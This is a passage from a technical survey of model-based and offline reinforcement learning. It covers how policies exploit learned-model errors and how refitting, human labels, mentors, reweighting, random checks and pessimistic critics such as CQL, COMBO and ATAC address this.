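Small simultaneous steps waste data, because the agent collects data to fit each model but then improves the policy only slightly on it. They can also cycle around an equilibrium without reaching it. Full best responses use each model thoroughly, but a large change in the policy takes it to states where the model is inaccurate, and a large change in the model then pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

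The remaining two schemes treat the loop as a leader–follower game, in which the leader changes slowly and the follower responds fully to each change. When the policy leads, the model fits the latest policy's data closely and the policy then takes one small step. When the model leads, as in Ross and Bagnell's loop, the policy optimises fully in the current model, and the model changes slowly because it trains on all the data collected so far.

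An exact leader update would account for how the follower's response depends on the leader's move. Rajeswaran and colleagues drop that part of the gradient to keep the computation practical, so each leader updates as if the follower's response were fixed.

Their 2020 experiments ran every scheme with five random seeds on four simulated robot tasks: turning an object with a three-fingered claw, orienting a four-legged robot, reaching with an arm, and manipulating a pen in a 24-joint hand. Both leader–follower schemes improved almost steadily, and the version with the policy as leader learned faster. Simultaneous gradient steps eventually reached nearly 100% success, but considerably more slowly and with rapid swings in performance. Full best responses made no consistent progress.

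Rajeswaran and colleagues also compared their results with published learning curves on a separate set of standard simulated benchmarks. They report that the leader–follower schemes needed about a tenth as much data as most earlier methods. With the policy as leader, the loop needed half as much data as MBPO, a strong method at the time that combines a learned model with a critic. All the schemes used an ensemble of models, but none of these tests included an uncertainty penalty. They therefore show how to stabilise the refitting loop, but not how it interacts with u.

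The choice of leader also affected how quickly the agent recovered when the task changed during training. When Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the length of the robot's forearm partway through the reaching task, the version with the policy as leader recovered faster, because it fits the model to recent data and can discard transitions that no longer hold. When they moved the goals to a different region, the version with the model as leader recovered faster, because its model was accurate over a wider area.

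Several models may fit the policy's data equally well and still disagree elsewhere. The usual definition of a leader–follower solution then assumes that the follower picks whichever of its best responses is worst for the leader. If the policy is the leader, it trains against the most pessimistic model in an ensemble. If the model is the leader, the policy seeks out states where the model is likely to be wrong, which a bonus for ensemble disagreement encourages. Training can therefore use disagreement as a penalty or a bonus, but only the bonus helps to find actions like C.

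### Agents without data of their own

The four schemes differ in timing, but all of them train the model on data from the policy that uses it. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how much such data matters by training without it. They used DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of compressed observations and trains its policy entirely inside that model, on 31 simulated tasks in locomotion, object manipulation and simple games.

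An "Active" agent collected its own data for a million steps. A "Passive" agent started from different random weights and trained on all the data the Active agent had collected. A "Tandem" agent received the same training batches as the Active agent in the same order and differed only in its initial weights, which would hardly matter in supervised learning.

Passive and Tandem agents scored worse than Active agents across many tasks, and their models had much larger errors on the states their own policies reached. In a small maze, only the Active agent found the goal. Chen and colleagues counted how many times each place on the agents' final routes appeared in the training data. The median was 650 for the Active agent, 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent.

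Chen and colleagues attribute this to each policy learning to exploit its own model's errors. The Active agent's data cover its own mistakes but not the different mistakes that the other agents make. In four tasks they examined closely, the critics of the Passive and Tandem agents gave high values to runs that earned little reward.

Bad models were only part of the cause. When Chen and colleagues gave the Tandem agent an exact copy of the Active agent's model at every training step, its performance still suffered, minimally on a hopping task and heavily on a four-legged one. This fits the bound of Rajeswaran and colleagues, since a model accurate on one policy's states can still be wrong on another's.

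Expert data did not help either. Passive agents trained only on the second half of the Active agent's data, which Chen and colleagues treated as expert data, did even worse than those trained on all of it. Expert runs show a few ways to succeed but cover few of the surrounding states.

Chen and colleagues found that the Passive agent matched the Active agent's performance when 10% of its dataset came from its own policy. They tested 1%, 10% and 50%, with the agent collecting 2,000 transitions at a time at regular intervals. They also tested an adaptive rule that computes, every 5,000 steps, the ratio of the model's error on new test runs to its error on the stored data. If the ratio exceeds 1.35, the agent collects another 2,000 transitions. The added data averaged only 5.67% over the 31 tasks, and the agent did about as well as with the fixed 10%.

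The adaptive figure doesn't count the test runs. Each check uses four complete episodes in the real environment, or 2,000 steps in tasks with 500-step episodes, which is as many as a triggered collection adds. Chen and colleagues note that designers could check less often, and that a measure needing no test runs would be better. Their method of detecting trouble therefore doesn't yet suit settings where real interaction is scarce, but their finding about the value of the agent's own data doesn't depend on that method.

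They also tried data from an agent that received ensemble disagreement as a reward. Passive agents trained on this data generally did better than the exploring agent, which had trained a separate policy for the task. On hard tasks, however, purely exploratory data contained too much irrelevant data. On a four-legged running task, weighting the task reward and the disagreement bonus equally gave better results than the task reward alone, especially for Passive agents. This fits the reasoning behind Ross and Bagnell's split. Their exploration distribution is fixed, though, and ideally follows a good policy, while a disagreement bonus keeps shifting exploration towards whatever the model predicts worst.

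### When refitting on visited states is not enough

A planner optimizes harder against a model than a slowly changing policy does. For each task, it runs a new search for the sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal, instead of using a trained policy. A gradient-based planner repeatedly adjusts the actions in the direction that the model predicts will bring the result closer to the goal.

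Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues measured how well the predicted distance matches the real one in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (December 2025). Their model, DINO-WM, uses a frozen image encoder and a network that predicts the next encoded image. On 50 unseen runs in a maze, the gradient-based planner kept lowering the predicted distance while the real distance did not improve. The cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences and repeatedly narrows its search around the best, showed almost no gap between the two distances. But it is far slower. In these experiments it tried 300 sequences in each of 30 iterations, while the gradient-based planner made 100 updates to one sequence.

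Agrawal and colleagues had two hypotheses about the gap. The planner may pass through states that the training data don't cover, or the model's predictions may vary so erratically with the actions that gradients lead to bad local solutions. They tested one remedy for each.

Online World Modeling adapts DAgger to improve coverage. The planner plans a route between the start and end of a recorded expert run. A simulator executes the planned actions and returns the true resulting states. The model then trains further on these corrected runs, and the process repeats.

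For roughness they used Adversarial World Modeling, which needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, it looks for small changes to the encoded state and the action that most increase the model's prediction error. The model then trains to predict the recorded next state from the altered inputs:

minimise over the model: E[ max over δ_z, δ_a of ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ]

Here f is the model, z the encoded state, a the action, z′ the recorded next state, and δ_z and δ_a the changes to z and a, each within a fixed limit. A single gradient step finds good enough changes, and training with it takes about twice as many backward passes as ordinary training. Two or three steps brought no consistent benefit in the two tasks where Agrawal and colleagues compared them.

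They tested the adversarial method on six simulated tasks, and the simulator-based method on the three that have fast simulators. The scores, averaged over 50 runs, are success rates in percent for the first four tasks, and similarity to the goal shape, from 0 to 100, for the granular material and the rope.

| Task | Original model, gradient planner | Online World Modeling, gradient planner | Adversarial World Modeling, gradient planner | Original model, cross-entropy method |
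|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Point in a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Passing through a door in a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Two-joint reaching arm | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Granular material | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |
| Rope | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |

Refitting on the simulator's corrections gained 20 points in the maze and nothing on the other two tasks. It also did not shrink the gap between predicted and real distance. On the block-pushing task, the predicted distance remained about as rough a function of the actions as before, whereas adversarial training made it visibly smoother. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that wider data coverage alone won't make gradient-based planning work.

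Their seventh task used real recordings of people wearing cameras. The planner had to choose changes in body pose, with 48 numbers per action, that would lead to a target pose. Over longer horizons, adversarial training reduced the gradient-based planner's error. On the longest horizon, the cross-entropy method did worse than gradient-based planning with either model.

The negative result for refitting deserves some caution. On the two tasks where refitting gained nothing, scores varied by 8 to 12 points between batches of runs, which could have hidden a modest gain. On block-pushing, the model trained for one epoch on 6,000 corrected runs, while adversarial training used the full set of recorded runs. The published pseudocode also trains on the corrected runs alone, without the fixed share of exploration data that Ross and Bagnell consider crucial when the model can't fit everything. The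 comparison is therefore better evidence about a brief round of refitting against a strong optimiser than about the loop run to convergence.

Even so, refitting might plausibly struggle here because each correction fixes the model along one planned route, and a planner that follows gradients through a rough function can find another flawed route close by. Smoothing the function removes many such routes at once. However, adversarial training relies on assumed labels, since nobody observes what would follow from the altered state and action. The recorded next state is a fair guess when the change is small, but in the door task, success could fall considerably when the changes to the encoded state were large. Adversarial training can smooth out errors close to the recorded data, but correcting a blind spot far from that data, such as action B, still takes a real trial.

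## Where the true labels for revisited states come from

Refitting corrects a wrong prediction only if there is a ground-truth label for the visited state, meaning the real outcome, reward or human judgement. In the loops described so far, the environment, a simulator or DAgger's expert supplied it. If the policy can't run freely in the real world, people can judge or compare the model's predictions, or a mentor can take over when the agent is unsure. A designer with no source of new labels can still give more weight to the old data that most resemble the policy's current states. These options differ in cost and in the errors they can correct, and most of them don't specify which states to label.

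### Outcomes from the environment

A policy that acts in its environment gets real outcomes for the states it visits, whether or not the estimator gave any warning there. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, used such outcomes to train a simulated vehicle to avoid a pedestrian. Five networks predict how likely each of 11 short manoeuvres is to end in a collision. Each network makes 20 predictions per manoeuvre with a random part of its units switched off, and the variance of all 100 predictions serves as u. At every time step, the vehicle chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest value of

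λ_v·(variance) + λ_c·(mean collision probability) + λ_g·(time to the goal)

This is an uncertainty penalty in the form of a cost.

At the end of an episode, the simulator returns 1 if there was a collision and 0 otherwise. Lütjens and colleagues attach this label to the episode's whole record of observations and actions. After every few episodes, they retrain the ensemble on random subsets of all the records. The current policy has to produce the episodes because pedestrians react to the vehicle, and recordings made with a different policy don't show how they would react to this one. Training took 20 minutes on a small cloud server. The label doesn't identify the manoeuvre that caused a collision, which only a comparison of many episodes can reveal.

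During training, λ_v rises from −50,000 to 200. While it is negative, the penalty acts as a bonus, so the vehicle tries the manoeuvres with the highest uncertainty and collects labels for them. In one test, a stationary obstacle was just in front of the starting position. With a constant λ_v, the policy got stuck and collided in 80% of runs, whereas the rising λ_v led to fewer collisions. Such a bonus could also reveal an underestimated action such as C, which the ordinary loop never tries.

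The drawback is that the bonus steers the vehicle towards possible collisions. A collision in a simulator harms nobody, but on a real campus a label of 1 means that the vehicle has hit somebody. These labels also become scarcer as the policy improves, yet the vehicle needs them to become any safer. If it collides once in 1,000 episodes, it takes 1,000 episodes on average to produce each positive label.

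Using a simulator avoids the accidents but limits the labels to situations that the simulator contains. Lütjens and colleagues trained a policy among pedestrians who cooperate in avoiding collisions and tested it on pedestrians who don't. The uncertainty did not rise significantly, although in other tests it more than doubled when they added sensor noise and rose more than sixfold when they hid the pedestrian's position. They suggest that cooperative pedestrians also walk straight ahead when the vehicle is far away, so the networks may already have seen similar behaviour. They also note that estimating uncertainty by switching off units (dropout) tends to give overconfident results. The lack of a rise is a problem only if the collision predictions were also wrong. If they were, more episodes in the training simulator could not reveal the errors, because none would contain an uncooperative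 pedestrian.

### Human judgement of states that nobody has reached

A person can usually tell that driving off a cliff is bad without watching it happen. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses this ability in a method called ReQueST. It starts with a dynamics model fitted to recorded data. An optimiser then searches for sequences of states that are plausible under this model and worth asking about. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of four networks learns to predict these labels, which determine the reward. The process repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions.

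The optimiser looks for four types of sequence:

- those on which the four networks disagree most;
- those with the highest predicted reward, which can expose bad states that the networks rate as good;
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which add unsafe states to the training data;
- those that differ most from the sequences already labelled.

In one test, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in testing. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods that get labels for states the agent reaches in training. Agents trained with those methods rarely reached the trap, so they never learned about it and failed 75% of the time. The ReQueST networks classified every unsafe state correctly, and the agent never entered the trap, even though no agent had visited it during training.

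The high-reward queries also exposed an early error. The initial demonstrations moved up and to the right towards the goal, and the networks had extrapolated that continuing past the goal in the same direction was good too. The first high-reward queries were therefore in the far corner, and labeling them "neutral" corrected the error before any agent acted on it.

In these experiments, however, a program with access to the true reward gave the labels instead of a person. The labels also describe predicted states, so they can't correct the dynamics model that predicted them. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that action B leads to a safe, rewarding place. The person sees a picture of that place and truthfully labels it as good, so B remains just as attractive. The navigation test could not reveal this problem, because Reddy and colleagues wrote its dynamics model by hand.

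Predicted states can also be hard to judge. In a car-racing game with image observations, the optimiser produced sequences that people could not have understood, until Reddy and colleagues made it start from real recorded states and stay close to the model's predictions. When starting conditions were the same in training and in use, labels on real data worked at least as well as ReQueST's in the navigation test and in a test on images of handwritten digits. Starting conditions were also the same in the car-racing game, but ReQueST did better there, mostly because the methods that used real sequences gathered data with little variety and rarely reached unsafe states.

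In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with paid contractors. Their agent sees a 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples. In one version it can fall off the edge, and in another it must not touch certain blocks. Contractors first explored the arena by hand, with instructions to avoid the dangers, and the dynamics model trained on their recordings. One contractor then watched short clips predicted by the model and drew a curve for each, showing how good every moment was.

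| Purpose | Data | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | 15,000 recorded runs | 160 hours |
| Reward predictor, first round | 500 curves on clips with random actions | 8 hours |
| Reward predictor, second round | 200 curves on clips with very high or very low predicted reward | 2 hours |

About 94% of the human time therefore went into the dynamics model, and only a small part went into the judgements. In the version with the edge, the agent ate two of the three apples on average. There were 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than with a standard reinforcement learning agent, which has to fall to learn to avoid falling. Most of the remaining events were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the procedure without the recordings that contained unsafe states, and the finished agent was about as safe as before. So the contractors could teach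 it to avoid the edge even though the model had never trained on a fall.

Accurate labels can still reward the wrong behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues asked for curves based on the distance to the nearest apple. The best policy under those labels would have been to walk up to an apple and stay there, so they had to add a hand-written bonus for eating it.

### Human comparisons of predicted transitions

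ReQueST corrects the predicted reward but not the dynamics model. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose using human judgements to correct the dynamics model. A person picks the more physically plausible of two predicted transitions. This resembles how companies train language models on repeated human comparisons of their outputs, except that the comparisons change the dynamics model instead of a reward.

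If the dynamics model gives the two transitions probabilities p₁ and p₂, training treats

p₁/(p₁ + p₂)

as the probability that the person picks the first one, and adjusts the model to make the person's actual choices more likely. For example, a model of a maze might give a probability of 0.8 to walking through a wall and 0.1 to being stopped by it. The formula then gives only an 11% chance that the person picks the stop as more plausible. When the person does pick it, training shifts probability away from walking through the wall.

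People comparing runs have to be asked which one is more realistic. In one of the paper's illustrations, a route through a wall reaches the goal in three steps and a legal route takes seven. A person asked which run is better at the task might choose the route through the wall and so strengthen the error that the policy exploits.

In the main repair experiment, Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained ensembles of three networks on mazes of four sizes, with 500 recorded transitions per network. They then used 1,600 preference labels to correct each ensemble. RENEW samples the transitions' starting states in proportion to the ensemble's disagreement, while the "naive" version samples them uniformly. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the model predicts correctly, averaged over ten runs.

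| Maze size | Before correction | Naive fine-tuning | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10×10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15×15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20×20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW's lead over naive fine-tuning shrinks from 6.8 points in the smallest maze to 1.7 in the largest, and the confidence intervals overlap at the two larger sizes.

Like Reddy and colleagues, Bhamidipaty and colleagues used no human judges in these tests. A program picked whichever prediction was closer to the true next state, so the labels contained no careless errors. A comparison also provides much less information than a real outcome. Bhamidipaty and colleagues estimate that matching 1,000 real transitions takes about a million comparisons when learning a dynamics model from scratch. If a person needed five seconds per comparison, 1,600 comparisons would take a little over two hours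 and a million would take almost 1,400 hours. Comparisons are therefore more suitable for repairing a mostly correct model than for building one.

Blind spots are also difficult for RENEW because it draws the transitions it compares from the model's own predictions. At a blind spot, the networks may all predict the same wrong next state with near certainty. The two transitions will then usually be identical, so the person can't prefer either, and RENEW discards ties by default. Even if the transitions differ, both may be wrong, and the label only favours the less implausible one. A designer could get around this by including a possible next state from another source in the comparison.

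### A mentor who takes over

A judge has to recognise danger in a description or a picture, whereas a mentor only has to act well when the agent asks for help. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyse an idealised agent that asks a mentor for help. They point out that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions.

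The agent starts with a set of possible world-models, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities from what it observes. At each step it ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds the policy whose worst result across the kept models is best. The follower in the earlier example similarly judged B by its lowest plausible reward.

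To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities. Let X be the value of letting that mentor act in that world, and let Y be the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Z is a random positive number, for example one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent defers to the mentor if

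X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.3, the agent defers when Z is below 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. The agent asks more often when the possible gain from the mentor is larger. When every policy the agent could follow has a worst case of zero, it always asks.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that the world-models have enough computing time and memory to detect, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

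1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the prior probability of a "disaster model". The disaster model matches the true environment exactly until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as the event has not occurred, no observation can count against the disaster model more than against the truth. If β is high enough, the disaster model therefore stays among those the agent considers, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any policy with a worst case above zero, and if there isn't one, it asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe the event in advance. But β may have to be extremely high. If w is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.99995.

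In the worked example, a mentor who knows that B is harmful never tries it, and the agent avoids B without learning its true reward. If the mentor sometimes chooses C, the agent observes the reward of 2.0 and can correct its underestimate.

The method takes up the mentor's time, and the mentor can still make mistakes, since the guarantee covers only the agent's own actions. The guarantee also assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities the agent considers. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how many times the agent asks the mentor before then, and nobody can compute the agent's beliefs except for very simple sets of world-models. Cohen and Hutter hope that workable approximations will keep some of these properties. The obvious approximation, an ensemble of a few neural networks, lacks the property that the safety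 proof depends on, because nothing ensures that one of five networks predicts disaster at a state like B, and at a blind spot they all predict that it is safe.

### Reweighting old labels

Sometimes no new labels are available. Some methods then use a second reward model, a network that scores a language model's outputs, to supply the labels, and others assume that every state the policy visits is a failure. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2020) instead makes better use of existing labels. It considers the design of proteins and materials, where a regression model is used in place of laboratory tests and a search algorithm looks for designs with high predicted scores. Like a policy, the search moves away from the training data and finds designs that the model scores incorrectly.

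They describe this as a game in which the search maximises the predicted score and the model minimises its error on the designs the search currently favours. After each step of the search, the model trains again on the old data, with example x weighted by

w(x) = (probability of x under the current search) / (probability of x in the old data)

A model too simple to fit all the data then trades accuracy where the search no longer goes for accuracy where the search is now, but a model that already fits the truth everywhere does not improve.

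Fannjiang and Listgarten tested this on the design of superconductors, which lose their electrical resistance below a critical temperature. They trained the model on only the 80% of materials with the lowest critical temperatures and ran six search methods, each with and without reweighting. Nobody made the designed materials, so the "true" temperatures came from another model trained on the full dataset. For CbAS, a method that already keeps the search close to the data, reweighting raised the median true critical temperature of the best designs from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin, and the chance that one of them beat every material in the training data from 0.11% to 3.78%. The median improved for all six methods, although for one of them the model's prediction error grew from 7.4 to 12.7 kelvin.

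Reweighting stops helping when a handful of examples carry nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

n_e = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 10 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 100 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.01, n_e is about 10. The model is effectively training on ten examples, and a large network can fit those and be wrong everywhere else. n_e can fall very quickly as the policy moves away from the old data. If the old data and the policy's region are normal distributions of the same width with centres d standard deviations apart, then for a large dataset n_e is roughly the number of examples times exp(−d²).

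| Distance d | Effective share of the data | Effective examples out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3,700 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 180 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 1 |

These distances are in one dimension, and small shifts in many dimensions add up in the same way.

Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest not retraining when n_e is too small for the model. Other options are to limit how far the search can move from the data, or to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. They used a power of 0.2 in the superconductor tests. In the example with 1,000 weights, that power raises n_e from about 10 to about 800, but makes the model less focused on the new region.

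Reweighting doesn't help where there are no old examples. If the dataset contains only action A and the policy now always chooses B, every example has a weight of zero and the model has nothing to train on. Policies also make the weights harder to compute. A design algorithm can calculate exactly how likely it is to propose each design, whereas a policy's visitation distribution depends on the real environment, which an offline agent doesn't know. The weights then have to be estimated, for instance with a classifier trained to distinguish old data from visited states, and the classifier may make errors.

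### Which states to check

An environment that returns a reward at every step labels every visit, so the designer doesn't have to choose which states to label. When each label takes a person's time or a laboratory test, designers usually label the states where the estimator is most uncertain. This works well for ordinary gaps in the data, as RENEW's maze results show. But the estimator's uncertainty is low in a blind spot by definition, so a designer who labels only the most uncertain states will miss it. The blind spot then remains after refitting, even though the model looks better on every state that was checked.

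Choosing states in proportion to their uncertainty, as RENEW does, gives blind spots a small chance of being queried instead of none. Suppose blind spots make up 1% of the states a policy visits, with uncertainty u = 0.02 there and 0.5 elsewhere. They then receive only 0.04% of the queries, so 300 queries have an 11% chance of including at least one blind-spot state.

A designer who picks 300 visits completely at random does much better. The chance that none of them is a blind spot is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the chance of hitting at least one is about 95%. The required number grows in inverse proportion to the share of blind spots:

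| Share of visits that are blind spots | Random checks for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If checks of 300 randomly chosen visits find no large error, the designer can be 95% confident that blind spots make up no more than about 1% of visits. Checks of uncertain states can't give this bound, because those states are not a representative sample of where the policy goes.

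The calculation assumes that the checks are independent and that each one detects the error. Consecutive states in a run resemble each other, so 300 steps from one run provide much less information than 300 independent checks. Taking one random step from each of 300 runs avoids this problem. If a human judge notices only 80% of the errors, the chance of finding a blind spot falls from 95% to 91%. Because each refit changes the policy, a result from one round doesn't carry over to the next. RENEW used its 1,600 labels over three rounds, or about 533 per round, which would be enough for 300 random checks and 233 targeted ones.

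The checks have to be run on states that the current policy visits. Both versions in the RENEW experiments started from states in the original offline dataset, so even the uniform version would miss a blind spot that only the new policy reaches. Sampling from the policy's visits also makes a blind spot easier to find as the policy exploits it. Once the policy in the worked example always chooses B, a single check is enough to find the blind spot.

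Evidence on how to divide the labels is mixed. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues moved from puzzles to two simple control tasks with continuous states, uniform queries beat uncertainty-based ones if each query compared two candidates. With eight candidates, and therefore far fewer training steps for the same number of labels, the uncertainty-based queries did better. They suggest that uniform queries cover such small tasks well enough and that ensemble disagreement is a less reliable guide to error there. Reddy and colleagues removed each of their four query types in turn. In the navigation task, only removing the uncertainty-based queries hurt performance, even though the high-reward queries had exposed the confident error beyond the goal. In car racing, removing the low-reward queries hurt most. Neither group tested a policy trained against the uncertainty estimate, the setting where the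 case for random checks is strongest.

Random checks are weakest at finding rare disasters. If one visit in 10,000 lands in a blind spot, finding it takes about 30,000 checks, and if that visit ends in a fatal crash, the policy may crash before the checks find the error. Querying the states with the highest penalised reward can find such errors sooner, because the next policy update will favour those states. However, this depends on a search that finds the high-scoring states, and a different search may find different ones.

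## Training the critic against the policy

When nobody can supply new labels, the designer can still make the agent more cautious about actions that the data don't cover. A critic can carry the penalty itself, without a separate novelty estimator. As in the method that Jiang and Xie describe, training looks among the critics that fit the data for one that gives the current policy a low value:

minimise over Q: E[Q(s,π)] + β·E[(Q(s,a) − r − γQ(s′,π))²]

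Q(s,π) is the average of Q over the actions that the policy π would take in state s. The second term, weighted by β, measures how badly the critic fits the recorded rewards and next states.

In the worked example, the dataset contains only action A, with a reward of 1.0, and the episode ends after one action. While the policy chooses B, the critic minimises Q(B) + β(Q(A) − 1.0)². The dataset has no reward for B, so Q(B) falls to the lowest value that the function class (the set of functions the critic can represent) allows. If the class allows values from −10 to 10, Q(B) drops to −10 and the policy switches to A. The critic then lowers Q(A) instead, but the squared error against the recorded reward limits the drop to 1/(2β). With β = 5, Q(A) settles at 0.9, still far above Q(B).

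### Conservative Q-learning

This objective also lowers actions that the data cover well. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the problem by adding an upward push on the recorded actions. Their method, CQL, trains the critic to

minimise over Q: α·E[Q(s,π) − Q(s,a)] + ½·E[(Q(s,a) − r − γQ(s′,π))²]

α multiplies the pessimism, so a larger α makes the critic more pessimistic. A larger β in the previous formula has the opposite effect.

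If the critic can store a separate value for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives the result of each update:

Q(s,a) = target − α·(π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1)

The target is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The data policy μ collected the dataset. The penalty lowers the critic's values for actions that π takes more often than μ did and raises them for the others. The average penalty over the policy's actions is zero if π copies μ and positive otherwise. With a large enough α, the critic's estimate of the policy's value is therefore a lower bound on the true value, although its estimates for single actions can be too high.

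For example, suppose 80% of the records show action A, with a reward of 1.0, and 20% show action C, with a reward of 2.0. Under a policy that always chooses C, the critic gives C a value of 2.0 − 4α and A a value of 1.0 + α. At α = 0.1, C has the higher value, 1.6 against 1.1. At α = 0.3, C's value falls to 0.8 and A's rises to 1.3, so the policy moves back towards A even though C has the higher reward in the data.

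In practice, CQL replaces Q(s,π) with log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), which stays close to the highest value in the state. The downward push falls mostly on the actions the critic currently rates highest, which are the ones a policy trained on that critic would prefer. If a state has two actions, with Q(A) at 1.0 and Q(B) at 3.0, B takes 88% of the push. Once B falls to −2.0, its share is below 5%, but it keeps falling slowly because it does not appear in the dataset.

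Kumar and colleagues compared predicted and true returns on three datasets for the simulated hopper. CQL's predictions were too low by 7 to 43 points, and those of a version without the upward push were too low by 23 to 157. The usual defence against overestimation is to take the lowest prediction of several critics, but even with 20 critics, the predictions were too high by about 2,500 to 885,000 points.

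CQL also scored well on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets on which an expert scores about 100. It roughly matched the best earlier methods on datasets from a single policy and did much better than they did on datasets that mix several policies. On mixed medium and expert data for a two-legged walker, CQL scored 98.7 and the best of the other methods scored 11.3.

### COMBO

CQL lowers values only at recorded states, but a new policy can reach states that the dataset lacks. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, extended the method to such states with a dynamics model. COMBO runs the current policy inside the model, starting from recorded states. It pushes Q down on the states and actions the policy reaches there and up on the recorded ones. The critic fits a mixture of data, with a fraction f from the dataset and the rest from the model. In the case where the critic stores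 separate values, each update gives

Q(s,a) = target − α·(ρ(s,a) − d(s,a)) / d_f(s,a)

where ρ is how often the policy reaches the pair in the model, d is its frequency in the dataset, and d_f is its frequency in the mixture.

If the simulated runs follow the current policy, every pair absent from the dataset gets the same penalty, α/(1−f). With f = 0.5, action B scores 3.0 − 2α. The critic can't lower B indefinitely as in CQL, because it also trains on the model's prediction of 3.0 for B. The policy settles on A only if α exceeds 1. An unfamiliar action with a correct prediction would lose the same 2α. The policy can't exploit a faulty novelty estimator, but the penalty also doesn't grow where the model is less accurate.

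Yu and colleagues argue that offline learning with a model doesn't require uncertainty estimates. They tested this on two tasks, making a half-cheetah jump and making an ant run at an angle, using data from the robots doing something else. MOPO's uncertainty estimator didn't accurately predict the model's error on either task. COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 741 for CQL. On the ant task, COMBO scored 2,777 and MOPO scored 2,531.

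The experiment is evidence against only one estimator, since Yu and colleagues tested no other in this comparison. When Lu and colleagues compared six estimators, the standard deviation across the ensemble tracked the error best. The experiment also doesn't show that COMBO did better because it avoided uncertainty estimates, since COMBO also trains its critic differently.

COMBO still needs a value for α. For each task, its designers tried a few values and kept the one with the lowest E_ρ[Q] − E_data[Q], which can be measured without running the policy in the environment. This rule probably favours cautious values, because a larger α pushes the difference down harder.

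### ATAC: the policy leads and the critic follows

CQL looks for a critic that does well against the policy which that critic would itself produce. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the order. In their method, ATAC, the policy is the leader in a leader–follower game and the critic f is the follower. Two quantities, both averaged over the dataset, define the game:

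L(π,f) = E[f(s,π) − f(s,a)]

Err(π,f) = E[(f(s,a) − target)²]

L is how much better the policy's actions score than the recorded ones, and Err is the critic's misfit, with the target averaged over the possible next states. The objectives are

leader: maximise over π: L(π, f_π)

follower: f_π minimises over f: L(π,f) + β·Err(π,f)

The critic therefore looks for a plausible account of the data under which the policy does worse than the data policy.

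The data policy μ scores exactly zero under every critic f. The term f(s,μ) is the average of f over the actions that μ takes in s. The recorded actions are samples from μ, so f(s,a) has the same average and the two terms cancel.

This leads to a guarantee in four steps:

1. By a standard identity, (1−γ)(J(π) − J(μ)) = L(π,Q^π), where J is the real return and Q^π is the policy's true critic.
2. The true critic fits perfectly, so Err(π,Q^π) = 0, and its score on the follower's objective is simply L(π,Q^π).
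3. The follower's choice scores no higher than that. Since Err is never negative, L(π,f_π) ≤ (1−γ)(J(π) − J(μ)). The leader's score is therefore a lower bound on its real gain.
4. The leader could score zero by copying μ, so its best policy scores at least zero and has a real return of at least J(μ).

The argument assumes that the critic's class contains Q^π for every candidate policy and that the policy class contains μ. It doesn't restrict β or require the dataset to cover every action.

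The example with A in 80% of the records and C in 20% shows what β does. If the policy chooses C with probability p, the critic's best reply is to raise A and lower C until the growing misfit outweighs the gain. The leader's score is then

(p − 0.2) − 3.125·(p − 0.2)²/β

and its best choice is p = 0.2 + 0.16β, up to a maximum of 1.

| β | Probability of choosing C | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.20 |
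| 1 | 36% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 52% | 1.52 |
| 5 or more | 100% | 2.00 |

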